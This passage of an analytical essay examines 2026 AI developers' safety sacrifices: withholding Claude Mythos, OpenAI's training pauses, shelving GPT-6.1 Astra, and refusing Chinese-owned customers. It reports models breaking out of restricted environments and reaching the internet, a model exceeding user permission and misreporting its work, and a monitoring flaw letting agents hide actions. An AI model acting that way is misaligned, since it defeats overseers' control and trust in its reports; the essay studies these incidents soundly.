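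Other companies have not adopted some of Anthropic's more expensive positions either. Anthropic did not sign a letter in July supporting a permissive policy towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but nearly every other major AI company did. Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, which must have been costly, but 80,000 Hours attributes the pause to OpenAI's discovery that its own model was extremely good at hacking.

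Written rules and outside assessors have spread best, and they cost a company much less than a lost market or a long delay. This makes sense if practices spread mainly through recruitment. A company can attract staff by publishing a framework without losing a customer, but refusing a large sale gives its rivals a reason not to copy it. The race to the top gives a developer fair reason to expect rivals to copy its cheaper measures, but it shouldn't assume they will match a $500 million sacrifice.

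### The cost of leading

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because being ahead also accelerates the field. A stronger model shows rivals what is possible and pressures them to release their own models sooner. It also helps its developer build the next one.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. They include $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude, Anthropic's model, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but a leading company's ordinary business still accelerates the field.

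Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade if even the best practices are still far from adequate. He also points out that Amodei himself says the race to the top can work from second place. But after the White House accord in September, Anthropic commented that "you can’t do safety from second place", a remark that Calvin put on his list. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled that better.

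*Two Anthropics* argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. If that is right, commercial success could weaken the race to the top, although Amodei expects a leading company to have more influence. The evidence doesn't settle which view is correct. OpenAI copied the promise of embedded evaluators when Anthropic was already its main rival, but doing so required little sacrifice.

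Some people who fear AI defend racing for a different reason. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. His fallback is for careful companies to build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when a less careful rival is about to catch up. He opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") because careful companies that stop would have no lead to use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both groups argue that they are the good guys and must therefore build powerful AI first.

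Buterin is right that the reasoning is dangerous when everyone uses it, since most companies think well of themselves. But that doesn't show that a careful company would lower the risk by stopping. Alexander's plan depends on how long the lead is and what the company does with it. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead when it needs that time for alignment. If so, Anthropic would lose little useful time by falling behind, and the plan would achieve little even if the company followed it perfectly.

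A developer can also set an example in a way that limits its losses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one company stop its frontier training on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and product work. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. It would lose some time but wouldn't leave the frontier permanently. The hard part is deciding whether others have followed. Irving notes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, but his plan would require the company to do so at least to some extent.

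### What a sacrifice can prove

A developer that warns of catastrophe sets a more effective example if rivals, governments and the public believe it is sincere. Warnings alone are weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company can easily issue them too. According to the economic idea of costly signalling, an action is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company wouldn't find it worth taking.

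A safety measure is evidence of a company's sincerity only if it costs more than the reputation it earns is worth. Suppose that a reputation for caution would be worth $300 million to a company through extra sales, better recruits and political goodwill. A company that cares nothing about safety would gladly spend $100 million on a measure that earned it this reputation, but it would not spend $500 million, because it would lose $200 million overall. A sincere company would still spend the $500 million if it valued the reduction in risk at more than $200 million.

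Amodei's "race to the top" theory holds that responsible practices benefit a company because they attract staff and sometimes customers. The greater the benefit, the more willing an insincere company will be to adopt them. This helps safety, since careless companies will behave better out of self-interest, but it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of a company's motives.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is a rather weak signal by this standard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement may have had little to do with the news, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy them. But for a company worth about $1 trillion, even a 0.1% rise is worth $1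 billion to shareholders, so the delay would have to cost a great deal to prove anything.

There is better evidence that the delay was real. In its prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the same critic believes that Anthropic did postpone something, though only the company knows the dates.

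Holding back Mythos is a stronger signal if Anthropic gave up as much as Amodei says it did, a "significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine sacrifices Amodei listed in reply to Calvin hurt Anthropic, and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. A forced sacrifice may still lower the risk, but it doesn't reveal much about what the company would do if it had a choice.

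In September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The decision may have cost the company little, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, had reported a few days earlier that its timeline for a listing was already slipping towards 2027.

### The charges of self-interest

Many critics think developers' warnings serve the developers by advertising their products, raising their share prices, or leading to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

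After Amodei's September essay, several Chinese commentators made such charges in a Global Times article, which People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems likely to determine the future of civilization looks like "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from China's cheaper open-source models. The Chinese state owns both outlets and has its own interest in discrediting export controls, but some American investors say much the same. Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic.

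The timing gives the critics some support. By The Next Web's timeline, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, called for a coordinated slowdown on June 5 and released a new flagship model on June 9. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed his September essay with the listing in mind. The newsletter writer Alberto, who thinks Amodei is mostly honest, points out that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. This counts against the idea that he invented his fears for investors, but the company may still consider its interests when it decides how and when to express them.

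The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California safety law, suggests it isn't trying to crush small competitors, because the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. But the exemption doesn't help larger rivals that give their models away. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (2026) argues that Anthropic's demands for mandatory testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation would restrict open models and give the company more control of the technology. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category.

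People who share Anthropic's fears have made the more damaging charge that it put its business and political interests ahead of safety. Mowshowitz reached this conclusion about the policy team in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), after somebody leaked a draft federal bill in October that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. The draft would have overridden important state laws, with weaker enforcement than a bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was kinder, calling it a "pretty reasonable" bill with better rules on auditors' access to information. He also noted that a company might have good reasons to distrust the executive branch with emergency powers. Amodei later said that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

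It helps to judge these actions separately. The table sorts some of them by their likely effect on Anthropic's commercial interests.

| Effect on the company | Action | What it costs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hurts | Strict blocks on biology questions | Sales to frustrated users | Some reputation |
| Mostly hurts | Holding back Mythos | Part of its lead | Some reputation |
| Mostly hurts | Giving 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | Some goodwill |
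| Both | Refusing companies under Chinese control | Revenue | Less chance for competitors to distil its models |
| Both | Supporting export controls | Goodwill in China | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Both | Supporting SB 53 | Political risk and paperwork | Rules that also bind its large rivals |
| Both | Warning of catastrophe | Mockery and stricter regulation | Attention, and a product that sounds powerful |
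| Mostly serves | Seeking a crackdown on distillation | Some goodwill among open-source developers | Protection from imitators |
| Mostly serves | Proposing to override state laws | Trust among safety advocates | Fewer rules to follow |

The actions that mostly hurt Anthropic are the best evidence that it is sincere, and the biology blocks may be the clearest example because they annoy paying customers every day. The actions with mixed effects are weak evidence either way. This evidence doesn't settle whether the measures lower the risk. A crackdown on distillation could both serve Anthropic and keep dangerous abilities from spreading. But when a measure makes the company money, profit is enough to explain its willingness to act, without the argument from catastrophic stakes.

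### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most effective signal of 2026 may have come from an employee. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining, resigned in September, and Hubinger replied publicly. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

He criticized his two employers for different reasons. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he thought people understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, though Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies shouldn't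 decide alone to build such systems. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly agreed in a personal capacity, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon passes the test of costly signalling better than most companies do. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from exciting its investors. An insincere employee would surely have waited for the shares to vest. He still held OpenAI shares, which could have gained value from hype about the whole industry, but by November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

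His sincerity doesn't make him right about Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what competitive pressure would do later. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If so, companies may be overestimating the replacement effect when they decide not to slow down.

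Coxon's departure probably had almost no direct effect, because Anthropic can hire another researcher. Almost all its effect came from the example it set. Four days later Amodei published his call for pacing, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Neither man acted only because of Coxon. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI research. Still, it is hard to believe that Coxon would have had as much influence if he had quietly stayed in his job.

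It is less clear whether others should copy him. Alexander's worry about SURA also applies to employees. If everyone who fears the technology resigns, the people least concerned about it will remain. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Both could be right, since the first few resignations attract the most attention and later ones might mainly remove careful people.

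### Whether safety work can backfire

A developer's sacrifice might do harm even if it is sincere and rivals copy it. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make an eventual catastrophe worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. If you give it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

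Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures, and large stakes make this argument harder to dismiss. Suppose an early failure kills 20,000 people if we don't take a measure, while a later failure could kill all 8 billion if we do. The measure then saves lives on average only if it cuts the chance of the later failure to below 1 in 400,000.

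Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be almost perfect, while a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. They are probably right that perfection is out of reach. But a catastrophic failure still isn't certain, so a measure might prevent one altogether rather than only postpone it.

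The comparison also assumes that the early failure prevents the later one. If developers carry on after an accident that kills 20,000 people, skipping the safety measure means suffering both disasters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously right. They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will come, and a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a bigger one.

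So a lot depends on how much developers learn from accidents. The incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, offer a little evidence. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, Nolan reports, yet on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Those incidents didn't cause mass deaths, and a disaster that did might provoke a far stronger reaction. But it would be reckless to allow one in the hope that the industry would then stop.

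The argument is also weak against the sacrifices at issue here. Refusing a sale limits who can use a dangerous model, and delaying a training run keeps AI less powerful for longer. In the climbing story, both are more like asking the climber to wait near the ground than like handing her chalk. Protecting model weights is like fixing handles to the rock, which the philosophers accept might be worthwhile. The handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall.

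The argument is stronger against safeguards that mainly make a more powerful model acceptable to sell. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous AI sooner. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and it raised $81 billion in its November listing. According to The Week, Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that Anthropic would spend the money on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. If she is right, some of the goodwill Anthropic earned through its sacrifices will help fund the systems it warns about.

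## Holding back models and what it costs

The clearest sacrifice a developer can make is to withhold a model that customers would pay for. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI in the autumn. OpenAI also paused training for days or weeks at a time, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model it had deliberately made worse at hacking, and Meta launched its AI agent months late.

### Claude Mythos Preview

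On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this was because Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

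Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic started Project Glasswing. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic would be selling to far fewer customers than it could have had.

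By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organizations. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It also wrote that the model could find flaws so quickly that verifying, disclosing and patching them was now the bottleneck. A head start helps less if software makers can't keep up with the repairs.

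Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos by February and released a safer version in June, so it held the model back for about four months. The June release is a little surprising, because on June 2 Anthropic was still writing that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It may have settled for crude safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, and in October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals a version with fewer blocks. If the public version refuses a lot of legitimate security work, Anthropic is still giving up some sales.

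### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's summer pauses affected training more than sales. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted time to secure its research systems and monitor its models more closely.

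OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait longer, because the company also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the restart date. If the hold began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime.

A separate problem arose on August 7, when early tests suggested that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability critical. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating and said its safeguards were now good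 enough for a release, and within ten days it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is arguably an earlier case, though Anthropic restricted a finished model and OpenAI slowed the development of one.

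OpenAI's rivals did not follow at first. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid, so it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted the pause with Meta's behaviour. Less than a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace itself, and in November Anthropic announced its own six-week delay. OpenAI's example may have contributed to this change, but the same incidents had alarmed both companies.

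The September halt was shorter but covered more activities. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

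During the halt, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several ways out, and some reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw they found in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. This 11-day pause had the clearest safety benefit of all OpenAI's pauses, because the company found and closed real escape routes before it resumed training. It could have run the same tests without stopping, but its most capable models would then have been working in an environment they could escape.

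At the end of September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. The two changes are probably connected, since a model that pushes through obstacles may treat a user's limits as obstacles too. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the right balance was difficult to find (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI kept refining the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Customers missed one version and waited about a month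 for the next.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller sacrifice than holding back Mythos, because many customers would have paid for the ability that made Mythos dangerous. Few customers want an agent that lies about its work, so even a company with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved Astra.

### A weakened model and a late one

Moonshot had a harder choice because it publishes its model weights and so can't block a customer or add a safeguard later, as Anthropic can with Mythos. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored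 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

The filtered model missed twice as many marks, 19% instead of 9.5%. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the previous one. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the missing knowledge back in.

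Holding back models also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect older software that gets little attention, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for this. The company may also have been influenced by its own government's policy. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

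Meta postponed Muse, its system of personal AI agents, by several months for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg uses the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. He thinks that people will only use agents that do what they ask, and that the risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be careful.

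He is right that Meta didn't need an agreement with its rivals to wait, and neither did Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot. But the Muse case mostly shows that a company will delay a product that might fail its own users. It is little evidence of whether market pressure would make a company hold back a model like Mythos, which could do most of its harm to people who never bought it.

### Measured and asserted costs

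| Case | What the developer withheld | For how long | Stated reason | Known cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About four months | Hacking ability | Up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations | OpenAI had a model with critical hacking ability by August |
| OpenAI's summer pauses | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until August 28 for the largest | Weak security and too little evidence of alignment | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down |
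| Astra | Work below the new security standard, and the release | About a month | Possible critical hacking ability | A 59.2% fall in Astra's computing power, mostly moved to other models | As above |
| OpenAI's September halt | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | No figure | No known matching halt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release | For good, with a successor in November | Exceeding permission and misreporting | One version of a product | No known response |
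| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack material in training | For good | Avoiding a new frontier in open hacking ability | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos |
| Muse | The product launch | Several months | Safety and security work | No figure | Zuckerberg did not ask them to wait |

The best measurement of what a developer loses by delaying a model comes from OpenAI's records of its computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after August 7, the chips it allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The chips it allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

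OpenAI used its chips for other work, so it lost the difference between what it would have learned from Astra and what it learned from that work, plus the time its engineers spent rebuilding the systems. The losses were probably larger in the first weeks after July 20. OpenAI says reinforcement learning declined sharply then but gives no percentage, and much of the remaining work on Astra was meant to test the new safeguards. Monitoring will keep using computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks.

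Being able to move chips to other work makes a pause cheaper, but it can also make the pause less effective. If Astra itself was the danger, OpenAI reduced the risk by working on it less. If the danger is that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, moving the same chips to other models may barely help. OpenAI concedes something close to this when it writes that discussions about the pace of progress should also cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

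The companies have claimed other losses that nobody outside them can measure, though the claims may all be true. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. On November 30 it added that the September halt had done real harm to its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The same essay called for shared standards so that cautious laboratories would not be at a disadvantage, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress how much caution had set it back. Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up a significant chunk of its lead by holding back Mythos is equally hard to check.

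The delays did no obvious damage to sales. On September 11, days after the delayed Astra came out, demand was so high that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Anthropic held back its best model for months and still raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Either company might have earned more without the delays. A halt to training has no immediate effect on revenue. It may lead to a later or weaker model several months on, when its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else the company has done. The effect on market share is also hard to isolate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all launched or delayed products during the same few months.

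Even so, the known sums are small compared with the stakes. If a catastrophe that killed everyone counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion, Anthropic's $100 million in free use would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 80 million. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the company paid only for the computing power, not the full price. The sales it gave up could be worth far more, but nobody has measured them.

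### Publicity and scarce chips

When a developer says a model is too dangerous to sell, it also tells customers how good the model is. In its April announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks, and listed its future price. People on Reddit debated whether the excitement was hype or marketing, and recalled how OpenAI had held back GPT-2 (InfoQ, 2026). Others accepted the claim of danger, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

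The announcement also had a political use. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited Mythos as the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and argued that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models. Such a law would also bind Anthropic, so the proposal isn't simple self-promotion, but it did give the company a reason to make the danger vivid.

The repairs are the best evidence that the danger was real. Software makers patched the OpenBSD flaw and others that Anthropic described, which they would be unlikely to do for an invented threat. But a real threat can also be good for business. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said he had spent eight years trying to convince people that cybersecurity was important and that "Dario did it in one week", according to The Indian Express. Arora's company was a Glasswing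 launch partner and sells protection against the attacks Amodei warned about. The publicity makes the net cost of holding back Mythos smaller than the lost sales, perhaps much smaller.

A chip shortage gives developers another ordinary reason to wait. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by restricting an expensive model. OpenAI clearly faced such a shortage in September. Siddiqui reports that while the company was turning away new Pro subscribers, Altman was discussing with staff whether to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals. A company in that position might welcome a pause that gave it time to catch up with demand, particularly if its competitors had to pause too.

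But this suspicion doesn't fit the August delay well. The chips OpenAI took from Astra went almost entirely to training and experiments on other models, so they did little to relieve a shortage of chips for customers. Anthropic's offer of free use also seems unlikely from a company desperately short of capacity, because $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens of output from Mythos. Scarce chips may still have made both decisions easier.

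### The risk that stays inside

Refusing to sell a model keeps it away from outside criminals, but the developer's own staff can still use it. Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos to search for flaws before it announced the model. OpenAI distinguishes malicious use of a model such as Astra from harmful actions the model takes without anyone's authorization, which it says can happen during development as well as after release. In August the company said it had considered the internal use of frontier models and their reinforcement learning runs its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems.

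The July and September incidents both began inside OpenAI's research systems, with no outside customer involved, so delaying a release would have prevented neither. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model that escaped in July was unreleased. Pausing training or internal use reduces this kind of risk more than delaying a launch does, which makes the September halt a better safeguard than its 11 days might suggest.

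Withheld models can also help build their successors. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Those figures cover all agents and don't show how much of the work Astra did. But if a developer keeps its best model from customers while its own researchers use it every day, the model may speed up their work just as much. The developer would lose revenue but might still extend its lead, because rivals wouldn't have the model's help.

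Zuckerberg offers one answer to this. He says that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its own internal systems. He considers this safer and suggests that other laboratories could give similar guarantees. The proposal suits Meta, whose business depends on serving many users, and people can still misuse a model that serves the public. But the proposal would at least limit how much of a company's computing power went into building more capable AI out of public view.

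OpenAI has instead added checks on internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, employee use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company also monitors all internal use that involves tools. But METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported their findings in October.

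## Refusing customers and countries to keep a national lead

Anthropic kept Mythos from nearly everyone for a few months. It permanently refuses other customers because China controls them, and it wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China too. Refusing these customers and restricting chips are both meant to maintain a national lead, which here is the time by which the best American AI models are ahead of China's.

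### Why staying ahead might matter

A misaligned model could kill people everywhere no matter who built it, so the danger of AI doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to favour one country. To conclude that their own side must stay ahead, people need four further claims:

- An authoritarian government with the best AI would itself be a catastrophe.
- A lead gives the country that holds it more time for safety work.
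- That country will use the time for safety.
- Refusing customers and restricting chips will slow the rival down.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for the claim about authoritarian governments. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach, but powerful AI could do that work instead. *2028* also warns about war and espionage. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, China's government would have had first use of its hacking ability.

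These are serious reasons to fear AI in the hands of such a government, but a lead protects against only some of the dangers. Chinese police can monitor dissidents with a model a year behind the best American one, and the paper describes mass surveillance in Xinjiang using much older technology. A lead is more useful against cyberattacks, because it gives defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did.

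Anthropic argues that a close race between the United States and China would push companies in both countries to release models faster with less testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate. That is plausible, but much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from OpenAI and other American companies, and a longer lead over China would not relieve it.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had long barred customers in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other places. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organization controlled by owners in those places, wherever it operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that such organizations were still getting access, for example through foreign subsidiaries.

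A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude. A joint venture split exactly in half doesn't meet the threshold of more than 50%, although Anthropic could still exclude it if the Chinese partner controlled it in some other way. The threshold counts only ownership by companies, so it doesn't cover a start-up owned by Chinese citizens living abroad.

Anthropic's main reason for refusing these companies was that Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff would rather not. It also feared that they would use Claude to build products for China's military. Its third concern, which is partly commercial, was that they would distil Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies.

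An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost by blocking sales to Chinese firms in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In a February 2026 statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had forgone "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. TweakTown quotes the company as later saying that nobody had told it to do this. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second may cover a longer period. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion when it announced the block, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%.

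An outside commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. OpenAI and Google also publish lists of the countries where customers may use their models, and both lists leave out mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic from countries not on its list. But in September 2025 these published restrictions depended only on where the customer was, while Anthropic's new rule also depended on who owned the customer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude and still sign up with OpenAI or Google.

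Businesses refused an AI model for ordinary uses are very likely to switch to another provider. Giving up $300 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1 in 27 million, but refusing a customer who then moves to ChatGPT hardly reduces the danger.

The rule could do more against distillation, because a company needs Claude's outputs to copy what is distinctive about Claude. But it doesn't seem to have stopped distillation. American security agencies allege that the Chinese company StepFun took data from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after announcing the rule. If they are right, the rule cut off companies that obeyed it but failed to keep out those willing to hide their identity. The rule is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to give up money than of any large reduction in risk.

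### The *2028* paper and Jeffrey Ding's reply

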